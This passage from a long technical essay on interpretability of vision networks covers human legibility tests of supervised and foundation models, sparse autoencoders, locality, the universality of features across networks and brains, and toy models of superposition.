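ViT-B beat all four foundation models on both tasks. The matching scores differ little, but their useful range is small because descriptions paired with the wrong images already average 0.19. Above that baseline, ViT-B scored 0.083 and SigLIP 0.063, about a quarter less. Using a CLIP model as the judge might have favoured CLIP. However, when Colin and colleagues tried six other judges, including a SigLIP model, ViT-B stayed ahead of the four foundation models and SigLIP stayed last.

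People were most confident about DINOv2, but they were worst at finding where its directions responded and agreed least when describing those directions. Confidence is therefore poor evidence that someone has understood a unit.

The size of ViT-B's lead in the *where* task depends heavily on how the heatmaps are made. A heatmap estimates which parts of an image a unit responds to by altering those parts and recording the unit's response, and different methods produce different maps. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a second method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 and CLIP shrank from more than six points to less than two, and ViT-S fell behind both. ViT-B's lead over DINOv2 and SigLIP remained large. Scores were likely to drop because participants had learned from the first kind of heatmap, but that gives no reason to expect a larger drop for the supervised networks than for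 DINOv3 and CLIP.

The new *where* task may have a flaw similar to the corn problem, because a participant who understands nothing can still click on the main object in the photograph. If the important directions in supervised networks respond to the main object more often, this habit would raise those networks' scores. In the experiment with covered photographs, a similar rule worked nearly as well as studying the unit. Colin and colleagues did not report how people score when they click without seeing any explanation, a control they had rightly asked for in the older task.

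### What the autoencoders left out

A sparse autoencoder captures only part of a layer's activity. It captured about 72% of the variance for ViT-B and 90% for SigLIP, so the pieces participants saw covered less of ViT-B's activity than of SigLIP's. The omitted part could be harder to read than the rest. Ranking the six networks from the least complete autoencoder to the most complete gives almost the same order as ranking them from the best-matching descriptions to the worst. Only DINOv2 and DINOv3 switch places, and their matching scores differ by just 0.001.

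Colin and colleagues dismissed autoencoder quality as an explanation because networks with more accurate autoencoders were not more legible. But a less complete autoencoder could also make a network seem more legible, since it may keep mainly the features that are easy to isolate. This can't fully explain the differences between networks, because ViT-S and ViT-B have equally complete autoencoders and still differ by nearly six points in the *where* task. Comparing all six networks at the same level of completeness would show how much this effect contributes.

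As another check, each autoencoder was trained a second time, and between 50% and 84% of the directions reappeared, depending on the network. Counting only those directions changed each network's *where* score by at most about three points, and both supervised networks still scored higher than all four foundation models.

The comparison may have been biased by its use of ImageNet, which supplied the photographs, the autoencoders' training data and the classes that defined importance. This probably suits networks trained to sort labelled objects. The choice of the last layer seems less likely to have put CLIP at a disadvantage. In the 2023 experiment, the later layers of both CLIP networks were clearly easier to read than the earlier ones, and this pattern was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet.

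### Capability and locality

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between legibility and performance at classifying ImageNet photographs, labelling the regions of a scene, or telling which patches belong to the same object. They concluded that capability and legibility are largely independent.

Six networks are too few to show that legibility and accuracy are unrelated. With six points, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. The correlations with the three measures of legibility lay between −0.48 and −0.60 for classification and between −0.54 and −0.77 for labelling regions. Only the third test gave values near zero. The 835 networks scored by machine had shown a correlation with classification accuracy of similar size, which would usually not be significant in a sample of six. Together, the studies are more consistent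 with a mild decline in legibility as accuracy rises than with no relationship, though the larger one used the flawed task.

Locality was a much better predictor. A unit is local if its response is concentrated in a small part of the image. For a heatmap with $n$ pixel values $x$, Colin and colleagues measured this as

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt n - \|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt n - 1}$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the values and $\|x\|_2$ the square root of the sum of their squares. If $k$ pixels are equally active and the rest are zero, the ratio is $\sqrt k$. With 10,000 pixels, a response covering 1% of the image gives 0.91 and one covering a quarter gives 0.51.

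Across the six networks, average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with the *where* score, 0.99 with the match between descriptions and images, and 0.82 with agreement. This is probably because people can point at and name a response confined to a dog's ear, but have to guess what a dog, a sofa and part of the wall have in common when a response is spread over all three. Legibility was also higher in networks that group objects into broad categories as people do, with a correlation of about 0.85 on one dataset and a weaker one, which was not significant, on another. Agreement with people about fine visual differences had no clear relationship with legibility.

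A correlation of 0.99 is hard to attribute to chance, even though several properties were tested. But it could come partly from the heatmaps, which were used to measure each network's locality and which participants also studied. If the method produces blurrier heatmaps for some networks, their units will seem less local and be harder to interpret, regardless of what the units actually do.

The earlier human data don't show the same effect within networks. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the local contrast in a unit's activations did not reliably predict its score, although they had expected units with a concentrated response to be easier to read. Both findings can be true, because they concern different units, measures and tasks, and one compares networks while the other compares units inside them. But if locality itself made units legible, both should have shown some sign of it.

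DINOv3 provides the best hint that locality can be changed by design. Its training explicitly encourages local features, and the model scored nearly nine points higher than DINOv2 in the *where* task, but people's descriptions matched the images no better. The two models also differ in other ways, so a proper test would train the same network twice, with and without the part of the objective that encourages local features.

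### Confused or alien?

None of the three studies found legibility rising beyond InceptionV1. This could still fit Olah's graph, which also shows a decline after human-level performance. Colin and colleagues similarly speculate that foundation models do well partly because of "superhuman" features that people can't easily understand. But because the graph allows for both a rise and a fall, with no agreed point where the fall begins, its prediction is very difficult to refute.

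Practice should still distinguish the two kinds of illegibility. In a comment on Hubinger's post, Olah described alien concepts as ones that people could grasp and would find extremely useful, but only with more and more effort. Someone who practised on such a unit, with feedback after every answer, ought to learn to predict its response to new photographs. Practice should help much less with a confused unit, because there would be no single rule to learn. The participants in all of these experiments spent minutes on the task and saw most units only once, so they had far less practice than the curve detector team.

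## Whether the same features form in other networks and in brains

If other networks form the same features as InceptionV1, researchers can reuse its feature labels, and it matters less that they did most of their work on an unusually legible network.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues supported universality with examples of curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They rightly called this evidence anecdotal. All four are convolutional networks trained to sort ImageNet photographs into the same classes. They also looked for two families of features they could already describe, so they were unlikely to notice unfamiliar ones. Cammarata and colleagues planned a comparison between models, but it isn't among the Circuits articles that Distill lists.

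### Same neurons, same directions, same similarities

"The same features" can mean at least three things. Let $f_A(x)$ be the list of activations that a layer of network A produces for image $x$, and $f_B(x)$ the list for network B.

- *Same neurons:* each neuron $i$ in A has a partner $j$ in B that responds alike, so $f_{B,j}(x) \approx c\,f_{A,i}(x)$ for every image.
- *Same directions:* a weighted combination of A's neurons has a partner among the weighted combinations of B's, so $v\cdot f_B(x) \approx w\cdot f_A(x)$.
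- *Same similarity structure:* the two networks agree on which images are alike, so $\|f_B(x)-f_B(y)\| \approx c\,\|f_A(x)-f_A(y)\|$ for every pair.

If every neuron has a partner on the same scale, the other two claims follow. The reverse is not true, as the rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues illustrates. A rotation $Q$ leaves every distance between images unchanged:

$$\|Qf(x) - Qf(y)\| = \|f(x) - f(y)\|$$

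The rotated layer has exactly the same similarities between images as the original, and every direction in one corresponds exactly to a direction in the other. But the rotated entries matched far fewer concepts than the original neurons did. Two networks can therefore have identical similarity structure even if people can interpret the neurons in only one of them.

### Correlated units can be different features

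Researchers usually look for partners by running the same photographs through two networks and correlating the activations. Suppose one network has a unit that fires for any fur, and another has a unit that fires for dog heads. Dogs appear in 12% of the photographs and other furry animals in another 3%, and nine in ten of the dog photographs show the head. If each unit is simply on or off, the fur unit fires for 15% of photographs. The head unit fires for 10.8%, always together with the fur unit. Their correlation is

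$$r = \frac{0.108 - 0.15\times 0.108}{\sqrt{0.15\times 0.85\times 0.108\times 0.892}} \approx 0.83$$

Matching units by correlation would probably pair these two, even though they would respond differently to a photograph of a fur coat. If dogs appeared in only 1% of the photographs and nothing else changed, the correlation would fall to about 0.47. ImageNet has many dogs, so it is closer to the first collection.

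In an early systematic comparison, *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights, then used correlations between neurons to find the best matching across copies. Only some neurons had close matches in the other copies. Small groups of neurons often spanned the same subspace in two copies even though the individual neurons didn't match.

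Curve detectors show how that could happen. InceptionV1 has ten, tuned to unevenly spaced orientations. Another network could cover the same range with detectors tuned to other orientations, so that no detector in one network exactly matched a detector in the other. Both networks would still have a family of curve detectors, but a list of the individual neurons in one would not describe the other.

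In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues extended the search to networks with different purposes, including classifiers, CLIP and image generators. They compared where in each image a unit responded as well as how strongly, which helps distinguish a unit for fur from a unit for heads, since fur covers more of the dog. They also used the matched units to shift and enlarge objects in generated pictures, so the evidence goes beyond correlation. Some neurons do recur in very different networks, but because the search lists only the units that match, it can't establish how much of each network they make up.

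### Shared directions

If features are directions, comparing neurons could miss most of what two networks share. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues addressed this in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Researchers usually train a separate sparse autoencoder for each network, with its own dictionary of directions. Here, several networks share a single set of dictionary entries. An encoder $E_i$ turns network $i$'s activity for an image into a short list of active entries, and a decoder $D_j$ has to rebuild network $j$'s activity for the same image from that list:

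$$f_j(x) \approx D_j\big(E_i(f_i(x))\big)$$

The training applies this to every network $j$, including $i$. It produced shared entries that ranged from colours and textures to parts of objects and whole objects.

Training rewards dictionary entries that help reconstruct the activations of all the networks at once, so it favours shared directions and could make directions seem shared when they are not. For example, one entry could stand for fur in one network and dog heads in another if the two usually occur together. Training a separate dictionary for each network and comparing them afterwards would be a stricter test.

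### Curves in a vision transformer

Curves allow a more specific comparison. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* trained separate autoencoders on the layers of three vision transformers and labelled about 6,600 directions by hand. In the second layer of the transformer trained on labelled images, it found directions that each respond to curves at a particular angle. Plotting each direction's response against the angle of the curve, as Cammarata and colleagues had done for InceptionV1, showed that the directions together covered the full circle.

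They also traced the inputs to a direction that responds to the upper half of a curve. Colour contrasts in the first layer combine into a line detector in the second, which feeds a curve detector in the third. Lines and curves combine into the more complex curve detector in the fourth. This sequence is close to the one in InceptionV1, although the transformer has no stack of convolutional layers and can move information between distant parts of the image from the start.

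The stages closely match in what they detect, but it is much less certain that they connect in the same way. In InceptionV1, some of the best evidence was the spatial layout of the weights, with the positive weights forming an arc. The transformer analysis averages each direction's activity over all the image patches and estimates the links from gradients, so it can't show whether the line detectors that matter lie along the curve. It is also a single worked example, and its units are directions, so it supports the claim about directions but not the one about neurons.

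Some of the transformer's other features reflect its design, and studying InceptionV1 alone would have given little reason to look for them. One direction in the first layer responds to an L-shaped corner when it lines up with the grid of patches, but not when it is split between patches. Others respond to a particular row, column or patch, whatever it contains, and together they cover the whole image. A transformer receives explicit information about the position of each patch, which probably explains these detectors.

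### 162 networks and 8,100 dimensions

Each of these comparisons covered only a few networks or started from matching units. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 networks and included the parts that did not match. Their method has four steps:

1. Run 22,248 photographs through each network, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and record the activity $z$ of the next-to-last layer.
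2. Make a table of how similar the network finds each pair of photographs, with entries $S_{ij} = \exp(-\|z_i - z_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$.
3. Approximate the table as $S \approx WW^{\top}$, where $W$ has 50 columns and no negative numbers. Each column, called a dimension, lists how strongly every photograph belongs to some group, such as animals or red things.
4. Pair the 50 dimensions of one network with the 50 of another, one to one, so that the total agreement is as high as possible. Repeat for every pair of networks.

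This gives 8,100 dimensions. The agreement $s$ between two paired dimensions is the square of the cosine of the angle between their columns. Because columns without negative numbers always overlap a little, the researchers shuffled the photographs 1,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the resulting agreement as a threshold $a$. A dimension's universality is its average adjusted agreement with its partners in the other networks:

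$$u = \frac{1}{161}\sum_{\text{other networks}} \max\Big(0,\; \frac{s-a}{1-a}\Big)$$

A dimension here is a part of the similarity structure, not a neuron or a direction. By design, the method does not depend on which neurons produced that structure.

The scores ran from almost zero to 0.54. To estimate the highest score they could reasonably expect, Mahner and colleagues fitted the same network's table several times from different random starts, and the median agreement between those fits was 0.84. Even the most universal dimension therefore falls well short of recurring perfectly. Networks ranked largely the same by average universality on a second set of photographs, of objects in cluttered scenes. Untrained networks scored near zero.

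### The dimensions that recur are the legible ones

Online raters then judged 1,059 representative dimensions, which the researchers had chosen by clustering all 8,100. For each dimension, raters saw the 64 photographs with the highest values and decided whether they shared an object or concept, a visual appearance, both, or neither. Raters chose "neither", which the researchers treated as uninterpretable, for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. For 80% of the most universal dimensions, the photographs shared an object or concept, with or without a common appearance.

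Raters only had to find a theme in the strongest examples, and the strongest examples for random directions in BERT can also share a theme. That weakness applies to both groups, so it can't easily explain such a large gap. The choice of photographs might explain a little of it. There were 12 photographs of each kind of object, so a dimension that picked out only accordions would fill just 12 of the 64 places with them, and raters might see no theme. But 50 dimensions have to cover 1,854 kinds of object, so few can be that narrow. The raters were only moderately consistent, as the typical rater agreed with the majority label about two-thirds of the time.

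Mahner and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't depend on raters. For each dimension, they calculated how much of the variation in its values came from differences between kinds of object, with the rest coming from differences among photographs of the same kind. The share from differences between kinds was about 78% in the most universal tenth of dimensions and about 29% in the least universal tenth. Dimensions that recur tend to group photographs by the kind of object they show, such as cats, while those that don't recur often depend on texture, viewpoint or colour.

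This result suggests that a good description of a common feature has a fair chance of being useful in another network, but it also means that looking for recurring features selects the legible ones. A researcher who found curve detectors in ten networks and concluded that networks are made of such features would be generalizing from a selected sample, like one who presented the ten clearest neurons as typical.

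The unreadable dimensions also contribute substantially to the similarity table. When Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the rest reproduced the table, universal dimensions mattered no more than model-specific ones. Within a typical network, the correlation between universality and importance was only 0.08. This test didn't measure importance to the network's decisions, so universal dimensions could still contribute more to classification. The researchers also acknowledge that their method can't separate features in superposition, so some of the unreadable dimensions may be mixtures of readable features.

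### Why some dimensions recur

Neither ImageNet accuracy nor parameter count predicted how universal a network's dimensions were on average. The researchers also compared groups of networks that differed mainly in one respect.

| What differed | Networks compared | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64, all trained to classify ImageNet | Not significant |
| Smaller or larger version of ImageNet | 12 | None found |
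| Training on images alone, with captions, or both | 9 | Captions alone scored lowest, not significant |
| Method of learning without labels | 10 | Contrastive methods scored higher, not significant |
| Collection of captioned images used for CLIP | 7 | Varied less than seven random networks |
| Visual task | 23 | Large |

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. They may be right, but several of these groups are too small to rule out much. In the comparison of nine networks, the best estimate was that the training method explained over a third of the differences, but this estimate was so uncertain that the result could have been due to chance.

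The training task clearly affects the score. The 23 networks in the last row shared an architecture and a set of images but learned different tasks. The average score for each type of task ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, against a median of 0.22 for all the networks. Networks trained on tasks about objects and scenes scored highest, and those trained to remove noise scored lowest. In a separate comparison of four networks, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored just over 0.10.

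Many of the 162 networks learned from classes that people chose or captions that people wrote, which may be partly why they converge on human concepts. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the nine-network comparison, networks trained on images alone scored at least as high as those trained with captions. But the images also reflect human choices, since people took the photographs and usually put a recognisable object in the middle.

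### Do networks take the same steps?

*Zoom In* claimed that both features and circuits recur across networks. Two networks could group images identically in the end but take different steps to get there, for instance if one separated shapes first and the other colours. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) tested for such differences by comparing networks layer by layer.

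Their measure asks whether images that are neighbours in one layer are also neighbours in another. For each of $N$ images, they find its nearest neighbour in layer A, then look up that neighbour's rank in layer B when all the images are sorted by distance. If $\bar r$ is the average rank, the measure is

$$\Delta(A\to B) \approx \frac{2\,\bar r}{N}$$

The measure is near 0 if images have the same nearest neighbours in A and B, and near 1 if the order in B is random with respect to A. The study used 10,000 images, so a value of 0.4 means that an image's nearest neighbour in A ranks about 2,000th in B on average. A few very distant neighbours can raise that average a lot, but layers with such a value are still only loosely alike.

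Layers at similar depths were the most alike in three of the four large networks examined in most detail: a convolutional classifier (ConvNeXt), a transformer classifier (ViT) and DINOv2, which learned without labels. Their early layers grouped images by properties such as colour and texture, and later layers increasingly grouped them by what the images showed.

The fourth network, iGPT, was a transformer that learned to predict the next pixel, and it differed greatly from the other three. All its layers resembled one another, and they were closest to the early layers of the other networks. Its middle layers grouped images somewhat by content, but its last layers lost much of that grouping. iGPT was the largest of the four, with about 1.4 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't make networks process images alike.

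The other three also differed from one another. The two classifiers discarded much of the information about colour, edges and texture in their final layers, while DINOv2 kept it. DINOv2's last layers were hard to predict from any of the others. The values were above 0.4 and reached 0.92, which is nearly random.

ConvNeXt changed irregularly from one layer to the next. Mahaut and Baroni trained a simple classifier on each layer to recognise a single class, and for one class, accuracy jumped repeatedly between 50% and 100% across layers. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class and they tested on a tenth of the data, so a few photographs could produce such a jump. But similar tests on ViT and iGPT gave smoother results, so the small sample probably doesn't explain all the difference.

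None of this tests circuits directly. Two layers can place the same images close together even if they use different weights, just as a fur unit and a dog-head unit can fire for the same photographs. The comparison can show that two networks process images differently, as it did for iGPT, but it can't show that they use the same circuit. The curve detectors are still the best case for a shared circuit, with detailed evidence from InceptionV1 and a sketch from one transformer.

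### Edges and curves in monkeys

Brains are a harder test of universality because they differ from artificial networks in their materials, their wiring and how they learn. The closest match is between InceptionV1's first layer and V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Neuroscientists have long described V1 cells with Gabor functions, the same striped patterns that appear in InceptionV1's first layer.

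Curve detectors have a looser counterpart in V4, a later area of the visual cortex. In *Shape Representation in Area V4* (2001), Pasupathy and Connor recorded from V4 cells in macaque monkeys looking at simple shapes. Many cells responded to a certain curvature at a certain place on the shape's outline, such as a sharp bulge at the upper right.

InceptionV1's neurons instead respond to the direction in which a curve bulges, wherever it lies relative to an object's centre. The two descriptions agree for an egg or a ball, because the upper right of the outline also bulges towards the upper right. They differ for a shape with a notch cut into its upper right, where the outline curves inwards. The monkey cells therefore support the idea that vision systems come to represent curvature, but they are not evidence that brains contain the same curve detector. Recordings of a cell's responses also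 don't show whether it gets its input from lines arranged along an arc.

### A prediction about texture boundaries

Neuroscientists already knew about cells that respond to edges and curves. Olah and colleagues wrote in *Zoom In* that discovering a feature in artificial networks and then finding it in animals would be much stronger evidence. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors to them as a candidate.

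Ding, Tran and colleagues later reported something similar in *Bipartite Invariance in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex* (2023). They trained a network to predict how individual cells in a mouse's V1 respond to images, then used it to make sets of images that differed from one another as much as possible while all strongly exciting the same cell. This is close to feature visualization with the diversity term, except that they also showed the images to the mice and confirmed that the cells responded.

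Many cells had a receptive field with two parts. The image had to contain a fixed pattern in one part and a certain kind of texture in the other, though the texture could shift without affecting the response. In the photographs that excited these cells strongly, the boundary between the parts tended to follow the edge of an object, with finer texture on one side than on the other.

The mouse cells probably serve the same purpose as InceptionV1's detectors, finding edges by a change in texture, but the two are only partly alike. InceptionV1's detectors compare how fine the texture is on each side and mostly ignore the exact pattern on both, whereas the mouse cells need a particular pattern on one side. The prediction has therefore held only in outline, which is still impressive for a feature that surprised the people who found it. A direct test of the details would be to show the mice the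 two-texture drawings that Schubert and colleagues used and check whether the cells respond to the ratio of the two frequencies, as the artificial neurons do.

### People, names and concept cells

CLIP's person neurons can be compared with cells that Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues described in *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2005). They recorded from epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. One cell fired for different photographs of the actor Jennifer Aniston. Another fired for photographs and drawings of Halle Berry, for Berry in a mask and costume, and for her written name.

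This closely matches the behaviour of CLIP's Spider-Man neuron, and some of the complications are similar too. The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, much as CLIP's Trump neuron responds weakly to Mike Pence. Patients can look at only a limited number of pictures in a session, so the cells may well respond to other things that weren't in those pictures. Labels based on a neuron's top images have the same weakness, but researchers have far fewer images to choose from when they label the cells.

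The cells and CLIP's neurons are much less alike in location and probable purpose. The cells are in the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory and receives information from all the senses, while CLIP's neurons are in the last convolutional layer of a network that processes only images. Brains and CLIP may both link a face to a name because the two often occur together, but do so by different means.

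### Whole populations of cells

A close match between a single brain cell and a single network neuron may result from selection, since researchers can search thousands of each for a good pair. Mahner and colleagues avoided this by using all of a network's dimensions to predict recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, an area that responds to objects. Networks with more universal dimensions predicted the recordings better (a correlation of 0.74). Networks trained on tasks such as removing noise may account for much of that correlation, because they had low universality and may also be poor models of IT.

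The researchers therefore split each network's 50 dimensions into a more universal half and a less universal half, and the more universal half predicted the recordings significantly better. They also tested both halves against human judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. The more universal halves agreed with people 42% of the time and the less universal halves 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. Both results support a link between what networks share and what primates see, but the effect in the human data is modest. Both also concern similarity structure, so they don't show that any cell in IT matches any neuron in a network.

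### Describing monkey neurons in words

Another approach is to ask whether the brain's own neurons are legible. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) tried to describe 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4. They wanted to test more photographs than a monkey could view, so they used a "digital twin", an artificial network fitted to predict each neuron's responses. They ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through it and picked the 15 with the strongest predicted response for each neuron. A language model then turned detailed captions of these 15 into a short description.

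They then tested each description by using an image generator to make new pictures from it and a program to adjust the pictures' angle, size and position to suit the neuron. A description passed if its best picture excited the twin's version of the neuron more strongly than 95% of natural photographs did.

| Test | Descriptions that passed | Random photographs, adjusted the same way |
|---|---|---|
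| V4, exciting the neuron | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V1, exciting the neuron | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V4, suppressing the neuron | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, suppressing the neuron | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The tests of suppression used the 15 least exciting photographs, required a response lower than the response to 95% of photographs, and left out neurons that are rarely active. Lad and colleagues suggest that the figure for V1 may be low because exact angles and stripe widths are hard to put into words. The descriptions mentioned familiar features, such as edges, stripes and contrast for V1 and combinations of shape, colour and texture for V4. One V4 neuron seems to detect eyes.

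This is a better test than asking whether 15 photographs have a theme, because new images generated from the description have to excite the neuron. It is still lenient, because only the best picture counts and about 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs also lie above the 95th percentile. A generator also tends to produce clean, prominent shapes, which might excite many V4 neurons more than ordinary photographs do. Pictures made from another neuron's description would be a fairer comparison than random photographs. If those pictures passed nearly as often as the ones made from the neuron's own description, the descriptions would be too vague to identify the neuron.

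Using the results to compare brains with artificial networks raises a further problem, because the V4 twin is itself built from an artificial network's features. It consists of a convolutional network already trained on images, with a separate set of weights fitted to each neuron, so it predicts each neuron's responses by combining the network's features. If the network has a unit for eyes and a monkey's neuron responds to something that usually accompanies eyes, the twin could use the eye unit and still predict the neuron's responses well on most photographs. The language model would then describe the network's feature instead of the neuron's. Ding and colleagues guarded against this kind of error by showing their images to the mice, and recording from monkeys as they looked at the generated pictures would provide the same check.

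## Splitting mixed neurons into legible parts

No single description covers everything that excites the cat-and-car neuron in mixed4e. If superposition is the cause, the network may still represent cats and cars separately, as different combinations of neurons. The legible units would then be these combinations, or directions in activation space, and researchers would need a way to find them.

### A car detector that dissolves into dog neurons

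In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues give the example of a neuron in layer mixed4c that detects cars and seems to respond to nothing else. Windows excite it in the upper part of its receptive field, and wheels excite it in the lower part. The next layer, mixed4d, spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

The network had learned to tell cars from dogs, and the mixing came afterwards, so a failure to learn the difference doesn't explain these mixed neurons. Olah and colleagues thought that mixing saves neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place in a photograph, so a later layer can usually use the pattern across several dog neurons to tell which is present.

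### Three features in two neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training produces this kind of storage in networks small enough to understand completely. Each network had to compress a list of features $x$ into a shorter list of neurons $h$ and then rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\; W^{\top}h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction that stands for feature $i$. For three equally common and equally important features in two neurons, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

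$$W_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad W_2 = \big(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \qquad W_3 = \big(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big)$$

Neither neuron is legible alone, since the first responds to all three features and the second to two of them. With $b=0$, the readout gives the following results.

| Features present | Two neurons | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| First only (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
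| First, with the second at half strength (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.75, 0.43) | (0.75, 0, 0) |
| All three (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A feature that appears alone is recovered perfectly. If two features appear at equal strength, each is recovered at half strength, and if all three do, they cancel out. A second feature that is much weaker than the first disappears.

So the scheme works if features rarely coincide. If each of the three features is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only 0.7% of cases, compared with half of all cases if each is present half the time. The alternative is to store two features exactly and always guess the average for the third. For features that are either on or off, the triangle has a smaller squared error than this alternative whenever each feature is present less than a third of the time.

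The ReLU is essential to this. Elhage and colleagues describe training as a balance between the benefit of representing a feature and the cost of interference between features. Without the ReLU, and with equal importance, the loss behaves like

$$L \sim \sum_i \big(1-\|W_i\|^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

Dropping one feature adds 1 to the loss. The triangle represents all three features, but each of its six ordered pairs adds $(-\tfrac12)^2$, for a total of 1.5. Without the ReLU, the network should therefore drop a feature. With the ReLU, negative interference adds nothing to the loss when only one feature is present, because the readout sets it to zero.

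The trained networks behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Given five features of differing importance and two neurons, they kept only the two most important when features were common. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The networks also tended to put features that never occurred together in opposite directions, and features that often occurred together at right angles. This fits the idea that car and dog features can share neurons because cars and dogs seldom appear together.

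Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear what generalises from these models to real networks. One difference is that the two neurons in their models can take negative values, while a neuron in InceptionV1 can't fall below zero after the ReLU. Vectors with no negative entries are never more than 90 degrees apart, so the activations for a car in InceptionV1 will slightly resemble those for several dogs, rather than being the opposite of those for one. A negative bias can keep a small amount of this interference from activating a later neuron, but not a large amount.

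### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

In the toy models, researchers know the features in advance. In a real network they have only the activations, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to work backwards from these. It approximates a layer's activity $x$ at one image position as a sum of directions $d_i$ from a large dictionary, each with a strength $f_i(x)$:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i\cdot x + c_i)$$

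Training adjusts $b$, the directions, and the numbers $e_i$ and $c_i$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\underbrace{\big\|x - b - \textstyle\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i\big\|^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}} \;+\; \lambda\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|}_{\text{sparsity penalty}}\Big]$$

The penalty favours explanations that use few directions at once. Suppose that cars and dogs have directions at right angles and that a car appears alone, with strength 1. If the dictionary has a car direction, the penalty is 1 (times $\lambda$). If it has only the mixtures "car plus dog" and "car minus dog", it needs both, each with a strength of 0.71, and the penalty is 1.41. But if cars and dogs always appeared together, each with strength 1, the penalty would be 2 for two separate directions and 1.41 for a single merged one. The autoencoder therefore divides activity according to what occurs together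 in its training images, which may not match how later layers use that activity.

### Gorton's return to InceptionV1

Gorton trained autoencoders on the same five early layers that the OpenAI team had sorted by hand. Their dictionaries had two to eight times as many directions as there were neurons being described. To interpret a direction, she looked at its optimized image and at photographs from ten bands across its range of activation.

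For mixed3b, she trained on the branch of the layer that uses 5 × 5 filters, where most of the curve detectors are. She then tested the directions with drawn curves of many angles and radii, as Cammarata and colleagues had tested the neurons. Some directions closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between them, so the network already represented those orientations even though no single neuron did.

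She also split up neuron 44 in the second layer, which the OpenAI team couldn't categorise. Its parts included brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrasts and complex Gabor filters. A neuron in mixed3b that detects boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side, separated into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

The "double curve" neuron split less cleanly. It responded to curves in two orientations, which suggested that it combined two curve detectors. The autoencoder found both detectors, but also a third direction that still responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected that this third direction was a failure of the method. She trained two more autoencoders with a larger penalty $\lambda$. As the penalty grew, the third direction's maximum activation fell, while those of the two single-curve directions rose.

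This supports her reading, but it also shows that whoever sets $\lambda$ partly decides what the pieces are. There is no correct value of $\lambda$, and a heavy enough penalty might split something the network treats as one feature.

Gorton presented her results as examples of what she thought was a wider trend, but wrote that "we don't aim to defend this in a systematic way at this stage". The examples are good evidence that some illegible neurons have legible parts, though they can't show what fraction do.

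Bozoukov extended the method to the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, again using examples as evidence. He replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the 32 strongest directions at each position. His results give one reason to be careful with Gorton's. In mixed4d, only about 40% to 60% of the weight of typical animal-part directions fell on neurons in the 5 × 5 branch, so an autoencoder trained on that branch alone would miss about half of each such feature. This probably matters less for the curve detectors, which are more concentrated.

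### Neurons and directions in human tests

Network Dissection had compared neurons only with random directions. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared them with well-chosen directions in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, which predates the study with the *where* and *what* tasks. They used the forced-choice task with photographs.

They didn't use a sparse autoencoder. For each of 80 neurons in ResNet-50, they took the 300 photographs that excited it most and factorised the whole layer's activity on those photographs into ten directions:

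$$\min_{Z\ge 0,\;D\ge 0}\;\big\|A - ZD^{\top}\big\|^2$$

Here $A$ is the table of activations, the columns of $D$ are the ten directions, and $Z$ lists how strongly each one is present. Because no entry can be negative, the directions cannot cancel one another. They chose the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 photographs and compared it with the original neuron.

| Experiment | Neurons | Directions |
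|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched contrast photographs | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, matched contrast photographs | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In the second and third experiments, the exciting and contrasting images came from the same or related ImageNet categories where possible. This makes it harder to choose by elimination, as people could in the corn trial. The advantage of directions in ResNet-50 grew, so crude differences of subject can't be its only cause. After looking through the trials, however, the researchers thought the problem was only partly solved.

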